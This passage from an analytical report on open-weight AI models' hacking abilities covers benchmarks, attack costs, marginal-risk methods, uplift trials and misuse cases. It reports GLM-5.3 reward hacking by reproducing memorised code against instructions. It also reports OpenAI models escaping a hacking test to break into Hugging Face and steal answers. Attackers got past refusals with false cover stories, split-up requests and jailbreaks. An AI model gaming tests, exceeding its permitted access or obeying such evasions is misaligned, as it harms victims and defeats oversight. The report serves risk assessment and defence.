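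This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. Completing a scenario "at least once" is also an easy standard to meet. A model that succeeds in one run out of many gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time, even though it would not be dependable in a real attack.

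Irregular's other tests raise a different doubt, because GLM-5.3 had memorised some of the code in training. The company planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, presumably because the model could recall the original program and notice what had changed. In some of these runs, the memorised code only confirmed a flaw the model had already found, so memory does not explain all of that 80%.

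A high score on planted flaws overstates how well a model would find undiscovered flaws in a real program, because an attacker looking for those has no clean original to compare the program with. Restricting internet access during a test doesn't prevent this comparison, because the model has already memorised the original code. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation may affect the absolute scores more than the ranking.

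In another test, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. It repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach the right answers, so a grader who checked only the answers would have given it full marks. Pogorelec describes this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the result that earns credit by ignoring a rule the test depends on.

The flaws that ExploitBench tests models on are public, as are the fixes and some of the analyses, so a model may have learned about them in training. The Japanese institute could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had worked out its exploits or remembered parts of them.

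### Six Firefox releases

Epoch AI avoided most of this problem by testing current software. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 attacked the Firefox releases that came out between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The experiment concerned the patch gap. Firefox has one, like Chrome, because its maker, Mozilla, publishes fixes before users receive them.

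The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, so they gave the model only the information that was public when each release came out. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page, without clicking or downloading anything. An attacker could use the same access to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in.

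The model succeeded against all six releases, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. It could work out a flaw from the fix, but Firefox's other protections stopped the first version of the attack, so it also had to diagnose crashes, abandon failed approaches and combine several stages.

The attacks on the most recent releases all relied on a second flaw that was not public. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Since several of the attacks depended on the same flaw, the six successes are not independent evidence that the method works. A seventh attack would have needed a different flaw in its place. Still, the experiment shows that a model can do more than copy what a fix reveals.

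Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole effort against Firefox cost more than $100,000, because the researchers also had to build a realistic offline environment and test their methods. The main uncertainty in the price is probably how much of that work an attacker would have to repeat. Spread over six releases, $100,000 comes to about $17,000 each. Firefox now ships an update every week, so if the same setup kept working for a year, the cost per release would fall to roughly $1,900, plus the $1,000 for the attack itself.

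The "unsophisticated hacker" scenario is therefore only partly convincing. The model did the hacking alone, but Epoch AI's staff designed the setup, and a novice might not be able to design one or have $100,000 to learn how. A group that did design one could share it with others.

None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Z.ai, blocked the work, and the model never refused. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but they say their activity otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. An attacker could use the same description, so even the monitored, hosted version of the model offered little protection against this kind of work.

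The researchers also spent about $100,000 on Chrome and failed to compromise it. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because they might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger model. As a possible stronger model, they name Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which early results suggested might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

ExploitBench runs V8 on its own, but Chrome confines it in a sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised component can do. A model can therefore take complete control of V8 in the test and still be unable to read files on a user's computer, so GLM-5.3's record on Chrome is less contradictory than it looks.

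### What a test attack costs

Hosted open-weight models usually cost less per task than closed ones, but the saving varies widely. UK AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Because it covers only tasks that both models solved reliably, the comparison provides little evidence about costs on the hardest problems, where a weaker model may need many attempts.

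| Test | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task that both models always solved | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Narrow task that both models always solved | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |
| One full-length run on The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| One full-length run on The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |
| One ExploitBench flaw | GLM-5.3 | $16.57 |
| One Firefox release, after preparation | GLM-5.3 | About $1,000 |

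A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model. V4-Pro cost one-seventieth as much but didn't get as far as the older models. A cheap run that stops partway doesn't help an attacker who needs to compromise the whole network.

The ExploitBench figure is per attempt, whether or not it succeeded. The Japanese institute spent an estimated $679 on all 41 flaws, and GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of them, so each success cost about $97. GLM-5.3 used more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach the first level of an exploit, an average of 11.3 million, but cost about half as much ($3.70 against $7.26) because its tokens are cheaper.

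Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3...* (2026), a machine-written French summary of another article, reports a lower figure of $20.40 for a reliable attack on Chrome, which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built in Anthropic's tests. The price is hard to interpret without knowing whether the attack defeated the whole browser or only V8. Epoch AI spent thousands of times as much and failed, which suggests that the attack defeated only V8 or targeted an older version of Chrome.

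Most of these are list prices for hosted models. UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it may have paid different prices. Someone who rents a server to avoid being watched would pay by the hour instead. At $16 an hour, the Japanese institute's run of over 74 hours would cost about $1,190, assuming the server worked at the same speed.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

A lag is the difference between two release dates, and it depends on which models the researcher pairs up:

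lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the closed model it matches

| Source | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined scale | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
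| Fasano and colleagues, exploits | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |

On Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines several measures of hacking ability, open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 was following a progression that Irregular had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That would make the lag eight months at most.

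Part of the disagreement is about which skill to measure. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on the cyber range. A combined index averages across skills, so a model that catches up only in exploit building may still look half a year behind.

The lag of four to five months in the last row of the table is calculated from release dates, and those are debatable too. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, but most people could not use it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights about two weeks later. A comparison of only the models that the public could use would leave out Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored well above GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, so its nearest match on that test would then have to be a more recent closed model, if there was one.

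Small errors in a model's score can also cause large errors in its estimated lag. For example, if an open-weight model is 200 points behind the best closed models on CAISI's scale, and those models gain 50 points a month, the lag is four months. If the open-weight model's true score could be 75 points higher or lower, the lag could be anywhere from two and a half to five and a half months. Kimi K3's position on the scale is particularly uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

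These estimates also describe the day an open-weight model is released, when the lag is shortest. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in June and five months behind in July, and its lag kept growing until a better open-weight model replaced it. If a new open-weight leader appeared every two months, each four months behind on release, the average lag would be five months. UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, so the release-day figure is safer for planning.

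These numbers do not predict the next lag. In July, the institute warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 repeated that jump in exploit building in August.

### From a test to a defended network

The Last Ones begins after the attacker has got into the network, and ExploitBench begins with a flaw that someone else has found. Neither requires the model to choose a victim or get an exploit to them, which are the reconnaissance and delivery stages of the kill chain. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated that those stages made up 27% of the average cost of an attack. Exploit building falls mostly under weaponization, the most expensive stage at 36%, so these tests cover the part of an attack where cheap help would save a skilled attacker the most.

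Even the Firefox experiment did not test whether an attack could reach victims. An attacker would still have to lead people to the malicious page before they updated their browsers, and keep security companies from noticing and blocking it. Firefox has about 200 million users, so an attacker could profit by compromising a small fraction of them, but stealing one particular person's files would be harder.

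Detection would probably make the biggest difference in a long attack. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of alerting a defender, an attacker would finish unnoticed only 19% of the time, even if they made no mistakes. With a 1% chance per step, the figure would be 72%. Models that run thousands of commands and retry after failures are likely to attract attention, unless someone trains or instructs them to be careful. But an alert helps only if a defender sees it and acts on it, and small organisations often have nobody to do that.

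Almost all these tests also require the model to work alone, whereas a real attacker could help it. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of a 32-step attack, and an experienced hacker might have got it past that step in a few minutes. The tests best show what someone with little skill could achieve by leaving a model to run. They probably understate what a skilled person could do with the same model, because none of them measured a person and a model working together.

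## What attackers could do without the released model

A released model adds risk only if attackers do better with it than with whatever they would have used instead. A 2024 assessment judged this added risk to be low for finding software flaws. It is probably higher now, because open-weight models have become much better at hacking while the best closed models have become harder to misuse, but nobody has measured it directly. The few controlled trials compare people who have a model with people who have none, whereas real attackers without the released model would have other options.

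### Six steps for judging added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for working out how much open models add to a particular kind of misuse. The method is based on threat modelling, in which security engineers set out who might attack a system and how. The paper applies it to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search for flaws.

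| Step | Their answer for automated vulnerability detection |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individual hackers, small groups or states use tools to discover flaws automatically |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have fuzzers, which bombard a program with odd inputs until it fails, and free toolkits such as Metasploit |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, layer their protections and pay outsiders who report flaws |
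| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of a malicious user succeeding at this with an open model |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Models can extend fuzzers and help analysts understand malicious software |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, invest in using them, and don't lose ground as models improve |

They concluded that the added risk was low. In a small demonstration, the closed ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both found the same memory error in a piece of code. But the same method showed considerable added risk when applied to sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let non-experts produce images that were difficult to make with older tools.

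Kapoor and colleagues included staff of Meta and Hugging Face, both of which had an interest in open release, but they stated their assumptions clearly enough for others to check. Their assumption about models improving looks the weakest today. In 2024 an open model could comment on a few lines of code, but GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on current versions of Firefox.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. For cybersecurity, they chose a 2023 study by Seger and colleagues, who warned that open models could help people write malware. Seger and colleagues didn't specify which attackers they meant, how common malware attacks already were, or whether the same help was available from the internet or from a closed model with its safeguards bypassed. Kapoor and colleagues claimed only that the study gave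 too little evidence to show an increase in risk, not that the warning was wrong.

The method doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits of release, so it isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model. It also can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### A formula for the added harm

A rough formula makes the comparison explicit. For each group of attackers:

added harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × (chance of success with the released model − chance with the best alternative) × harm per success

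The total is the sum across all groups. A group's "best alternative" is the best one it could get and use. If that works better than the released model, the difference is negative, but the release adds nothing because those attackers would keep using the alternative.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 novices each attempt five attacks a year and cause $20,000 of harm per success, and 100 experts each attempt 20 a year and cause $1 million of harm per success. With the released model, novices succeed 3% of the time and experts 30%.

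| Best alternative | Novices' chance without the release | Harm added by novices | Experts' chance without the release | Harm added by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional tools | 0.1% | $29 million | 20% | $200 million |
| An earlier open model | 2% | $10 million | 28% | $40 million |
| An equally good closed model that both groups can misuse | 3% | $0 | 30% | $0 |
| An equally good closed model that only experts can misuse | 2% | $10 million | 30% | $0 |

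The released model is the same in every row, yet it adds anything from nothing to $229 million a year. The group to worry about changes too. Experts account for most of the added harm if the alternative is conventional tools, and novices for all of it if only experts can get around a closed model's safeguards. (In that case the novices fall back on the earlier open model.)

This formula holds the number of attackers, the attempts each makes and the harm per success fixed, although a release could raise all three. If these and the success rate each rose by 20%, total harm would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). A more complete calculation would subtract the total harm without the release from the total harm with it.

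*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack in this more complete way. It splits each attack into steps that must all succeed and multiplies their chances of success. Small improvements therefore compound. If AI raised the chance of success at each of five steps from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing the attack would rise from about 3% to 8%.

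They estimated that the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Their baseline was little or no use of AI (the first row of the table), so the result suggests that AI as a whole helps attackers but doesn't show how much any one release adds.

The estimates are also shaky. Nine security experts made the estimates for one scenario, and language models playing experts made them for the other scenarios. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the amount of damage, than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

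Even the groups of attackers are hard to define. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the safety policies of twelve AI developers and finds that many describe attackers only with labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and that five don't describe cyber attackers at all. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions.

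Zhang would describe attackers by their skills, organisation, equipment, money and time. One category Zhang cites, from the research organisation RAND, is a single person who is good at information security and has a few weeks and up to $10,000. That person could afford to strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3. A developer that assumed its attackers were beginners with no money would reach a different conclusion from one that assumed an attacker like this, even if both ran the same tests.

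### Conventional tools and earlier open models

Free hacking tools are a good alternative to a released model for experts, but novices often can't tell which tool to use or what to do when it fails. Unskilled attackers used to need ready-made code from better programmers even to exploit a known flaw. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that an AI agent can now write and run that code for them. Much of a model's value to a novice may therefore be that it makes existing tools usable.

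Earlier open models are a more demanding comparison because nobody can withdraw them. Whether they are a good substitute for a newer model depends on the task. GLM-5.2 would have been a poor substitute for GLM-5.3 at building exploits, since its ExploitBench score was less than half of GLM-5.3's. But a newer model adds little for tasks the older one already did reliably, such as solving the simpler puzzles in the British tests.

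A newer model's compliance with hacking requests may also add little to what attackers can already do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI.

A fair comparison would give the older model the same fine-tuning and supporting software as the new one. Otherwise, it would overstate what the release adds. Testing the new model only on the day it comes out can understate what it adds. Tse and colleagues note that a comparison at release can't show how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards further.

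### Closed models obtained by deception or theft

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations and steal information. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

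The operators got past Claude's refusals by falsely claiming to be testing defences for legitimate security companies, and by splitting the attacks into small jobs that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, mostly with freely available security tools. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

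This is good evidence that a determined group could make a leading closed model help with real attacks, at least in 2025. It is weaker evidence of how much the model added, because a state-sponsored group presumably already had skilled hackers, and Anthropic doesn't estimate what they would have achieved without Claude.

The clearest gain was probably in the number of intrusions attackers could attempt. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its results. Even with ten minutes of review for every hour of Claude's work, one operator could in principle supervise about six intrusions at once. But some of the passwords Claude reported didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

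Using a closed model also exposed the group to monitoring by the developer, which it would have avoided by running an open-weight model privately. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity, and over the next ten days it banned accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. These measures came too late to prevent every intrusion, but they could still limit the damage.

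Other attackers steal access instead of lying to get it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several cases between December 2025 and August 2026 that involved stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. The activist targeted 42 organisations and gained internal access to at least 14. The keys' owners paid for the computing, and the attacker's requests were mixed in with theirs.

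Criminals also trade stolen keys, though buyers can't be sure what they are getting. One group sold cheap access to "Claude" that connected customers to a different model, and its software stole their passwords.

A third route is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. According to The Next Web, the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers can fix jailbreaks once they learn of them, so this route is less reliable than having the weights.

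Attackers seem to be getting more out of closed models. In a separate review of a year of misuse, Anthropic rated 33% of the attackers it studied as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. The figures cover only the attackers Anthropic found, so part of the rise could come from changes in detection. Still, a comparison that assumes attackers can't use closed models would be wrong.

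### Why better safeguards elsewhere raise the added risk

Suppose a closed model and a new open-weight model are equally good at hacking. Let *p* be an attacker's chance of success with either of them, *f* the chance with the next-best option, and *a* the share of attempts in which the attacker manages to misuse the closed model. Without the open release, the attacker's overall chance is *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *f*. With it, the chance is *p*, so the release adds:

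added chance = (1 − *a*) × (*p* − *f*)

An attack might succeed 30% of the time with the model's help (*p*) and 10% of the time without it (*f*). If attackers can misuse the closed model in 90% of attempts, releasing the open model adds two percentage points to their success rate. If better safeguards cut that share to 20%, the same release adds 16 points. The open model is equally capable in both cases, but in the second it lets attackers avoid stronger safeguards.

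There is some evidence that *a* has fallen for the strongest closed models. SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Anthropic found malicious hacking on other Claude models but none on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Still, vetting users before giving them access should make deception harder, because a stranger can't just open an account and invent a cover story.

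GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but most people had no access to Mythos Preview. Their realistic alternative to GLM-5.3 was a weaker open model or a closed model with stronger refusals. GLM-5.3 therefore probably added more risk than a comparison of the two models' scores would suggest.

Developers can miss this effect if they compare an open model with an unprotected closed one. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues used a version of the closed model o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get through jailbreaks or by splitting up requests. They called this an upper bound. It is equivalent to setting *a* to 100% in the formula, so an equally capable open model adds no risk by definition.

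Tse and colleagues propose that precautions for an open model should depend on how its abilities compare with those of the best closed models. Models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, and those well below them would get lighter checks. The proposal is practical, but it considers only ability. An open model somewhat behind the best closed ones could still be the most useful model that attackers can get.

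### Many small steps

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases can add up. Suppose each new open model raises expected harm by 10% over the previous one, and developers consider a 10% increase acceptable. After ten releases, each acceptable by that standard, expected harm is about 2.6 times its original level.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope" and argues that developers shouldn't judge an open release only against the previous one. The problem can arise even without a long series of releases, such as when two developers are each about to publish an equally dangerous model. Each can truthfully say that attackers will soon have the other's model anyway, so its own adds no risk. If both publish, together they cause a large increase in risk that neither assessment shows.

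Supporters of the marginal approach can reply that it helps a developer decide whether to release a model. If attackers can already do the same damage with last year's model, holding back this year's won't protect anyone and will deprive defenders and researchers of a useful tool. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that attention to marginal risk helps keep restrictions in proportion to the danger. It adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

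The report's solution is to set a stable limit on tolerable risk before making marginal comparisons. In the example where each release raises harm by 10%, a limit of twice the original harm would stop the eighth release, which would bring harm to 2.14 times its original level. Such a limit needs a fixed starting point, and Murray and colleagues' baseline of little or no AI would serve, even though it is the wrong baseline for estimating what one release adds.

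OpenAI used both kinds of test for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues checked whether the model came near the company's "High" level of dangerous ability and compared it with models that people could already use. They gave the comparison more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do little about a model after publishing its weights. The *Intolerable Risk* recommendations use the same fact to argue nearly the opposite, that existing models are an unsafe baseline because nobody can recall them.

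These positions are compatible if the fixed limit is used to judge when the total danger has become too great, and the marginal comparison is used to judge whether withholding a particular model would reduce it. The difficult case is a model that exceeds the limit when another developer has already published one just as dangerous, because withholding the second model would achieve little. A fixed limit therefore works best if developers agree on it before any of them crosses it, but competition between them makes agreement hard.

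### Trials with people

Researchers need an uplift trial to measure how much a model helps a person. They give the model to some people, withhold it from similar people and compare the results. Very few such trials exist for hacking.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such study, which RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted hacking challenges, including three complete attack chains. Half the participants could use leading closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

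Most of the differences in how many people completed a whole chain were too small to rule out chance. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The models helped novices most with the first questions, which suggests that the models were more useful for getting started than for finishing.

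An 18-point gain could matter a great deal in practice, but a trial of this size can't measure it precisely. With 40 novices in each group, for example, the margin of error would be about 20 points. Refusals also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times.

These results were soon out of date. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operator occasionally dealt with a stuck process and gave simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. The test had no control group, but it strongly suggests that the earlier participants would have done much better with the newer tools.

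A more recent trial did find a large effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people, mainly by penetration-testing experience. They gave one person in each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which they chose partly because it seldom interrupted authorised work with safety objections. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. The researchers awarded points for each security problem according to its severity, and also had the model attempt the attack by itself.

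| Result | People with the model | People without it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of problems found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Actions against forbidden targets (total) | 505 | 8 | 73 |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The model did well alone, but it never got beyond the outer part of the network, though most of the people working with it did. So tests of a model by itself can understate what a person could do with it, at least in long attacks. Skill still mattered, since the highest individual score came from someone working without AI.

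Four people accounted for most of the actions against forbidden targets. A criminal has no agreed limits, but an agent that accesses machines it doesn't need is more likely to set off an alarm.

Findings from other studies differ on who benefits most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained the most and less-skilled teams did worse. Hack The Box, the company that ran the study, did not assign AI agents to teams at random, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others in other ways.

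EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) summarises a study of reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code. AI brought novices to expert level at understanding programs. It was least useful for finding vulnerabilities, because it raised too many false alarms.

A well-designed trial can also show that a worrying test score doesn't translate into practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. This makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

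None of the hacking trials measures marginal risk, because their control groups had no AI, which is no longer a realistic comparison. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 95% of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used AI tools for that work in the past year. The respondents were volunteers from security communities, who may use AI more than most people, but attackers can get the same tools.

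To measure marginal risk, a trial would need another group using the best alternative, such as an earlier open model or a closed model with its safeguards on. Two groups with AI would probably differ less than a group with AI and a group without it, so the trial would also need many more people. Reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 people in each group, whereas Yu and colleagues had 20.

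## Attacks and defence since capable weights were released

Criminals have used open-weight models since at least 2023, but most documented cases are small and few clearly involve fine-tuning. Two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence of serious attacks that relied on the model. The shortage of evidence is hard to interpret because investigators usually can't tell which model an attacker ran in private. Defenders have also used open-weight models to investigate a break-in and find software flaws, but maintainers are falling behind on fixing flaws.

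### Criminal chatbots and malware

In July 2023, the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot for sale on a criminal forum. The seller claimed to have built it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, on data about malware. SlashNext used it to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice, and found the result persuasive. GPT-J was weak at programming even for its time, so WormGPT was probably more useful for fraud than for hacking. The seller closed the service within weeks, after press attention.

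Later sellers reused the WormGPT name. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks got two of these chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the other on xAI's closed Grok. The sellers had mainly instructed the models to ignore their safeguards, though Cato thought they might also have done some fine-tuning. Since buyers could get much the same service from either model, the case is weak evidence that open weights added risk.

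Some malware calls a language model while it runs. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, reported one example, LAMEHUG, in July 2025, after attackers had emailed it to Ukrainian officials. On an infected machine, LAMEHUG sent task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an unmodified open-weight model hosted online, and received commands for listing the hardware and copying documents. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military intelligence group APT28. The model probably added little, because the commands were routine and a programmer could have written them into the malware in advance.

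A month later, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, which used the smaller of OpenAI's gpt-oss models to write its scripts. PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. ESET could identify the model from the program and its prompts, but could not tell from them that nobody had used PromptLock in an attack.

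A larger campaign in early 2026 relied more on weak passwords than on AI. Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker had used commercial AI services while breaking into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker guessed passwords on management pages exposed to the internet and gave up on better-defended networks. The security blog Cyber and Ramen examined a server the attacker had left unprotected. It found programs that sent information about victims' networks to DeepSeek and Claude, which returned plans for the next steps. Amazon called the services commercial, so the attacker probably used a hosted DeepSeek model rather than downloading one.

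### Hijacked model servers

Renting a server to run a model costs money and leaves a payment trail, so some attackers use a stranger's machine instead. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attacker's software sent it a complete set of working instructions. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026), the operators wanted the model to scan for targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency.

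The operators supplied about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. They relied on a jailbreak, part of which described reading secret files as ordinary development work. Fine-tuning would have been impractical because they couldn't know which model would respond.

The software searches for private model servers, which mostly run open-weight models, and for gateways to companies' paid accounts. Hijacking a private server suits an attacker because the owner may notice only that the machine is slow.

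There is little evidence of damage. The decoy received over 127,000 outside requests, but most were scans for model servers, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed configuration files. The decoy didn't follow the instructions it captured, so Symantec learned what the operators intended but not whether a model could have carried them out.

### Intrusions with no model named

On 10 May 2026, an intruder broke into a public server through a flaw in Marimo, a tool for data analysis. The intruder took two cloud credentials from the server, used them to get a key to another machine and copied a database, all in under an hour, according to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*. Sysdig, the security company that observed the intrusion, judged that an AI agent had led everything after the initial break-in. GLM-5.2 came out a month later, so attackers evidently didn't need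 that model for such an intrusion.

Microsoft attributes a larger campaign to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, according to Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a machine-written French summary of an English newsletter. The group used ARTEX, an openly available agent framework for penetration testing, against the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations. It made about 2,900 login attempts a minute and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours.

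The login rate is weak evidence that AI made a difference, because a simple password-guessing program could manage 1.3 attempts a minute for each organisation. Gaining privileged access within three hours is stronger evidence, because the intruder has to decide what to try after logging in. But agent frameworks usually work with whichever model the user connects, so identifying ARTEX doesn't show whether the group used an open-weight model.

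### Why private models leave little evidence

Investigators identified a model in these cases only when a criminal exposed some information about it.

| Case | Evidence about the model | Fine-tuned? | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | The seller's claim | Claimed by the seller | No specific losses |
| WormGPT on Mixtral (2025) | The chatbot's hidden instructions | Possibly | No specific losses |
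| LAMEHUG (2025) | The model's name inside the malware | No | Extent not public |
| FortiGate campaign (2026) | Files on the attacker's unprotected server | No sign of it | Over 600 firewalls |
| Symantec's decoy (2026) | None, since any model could answer | No | Unknown |
| Marimo intrusion (2026) | None public | Unknown | One database copied |
| Storm-0940 (2026) | Only the framework's name | Unknown | Privileged access in some cases |

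An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private machine may leave none of these clues. The victim sees commands, network traffic and perhaps some code, which a different model or a person could have produced.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to identify the model used in an attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Investigators had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and could tell that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, but not which model it used. They suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

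Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face. The models, with their refusals reduced, had escaped from an internal hacking test to steal the answers. OpenAI's security team had noticed the unusual activity on the company's own systems. If a criminal group had run an open-weight model on its own server, no developer would have had records of the activity. Lee (2026) raises the same problem between states in *Dark models*, arguing that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

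This makes public case counts misleading. Suppose attackers carry out 100 campaigns with closed models and 100 with privately hosted open-weight models. If developers catch half of the closed-model campaigns, and investigators identify the model in 2% of the open-weight ones, the public record will contain 50 closed-model cases and two open-weight cases. A reader would think attackers favoured closed models by 25 to 1, although they used both equally.

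Investigators may never identify the model used in an attack, but attackers can't easily hide disastrous damage. A hospital, for example, knows when it can't open its records. Total damage is therefore a better measure than the number of cases traced to open-weight models, even though it includes attacks that involved no AI.

### Black October

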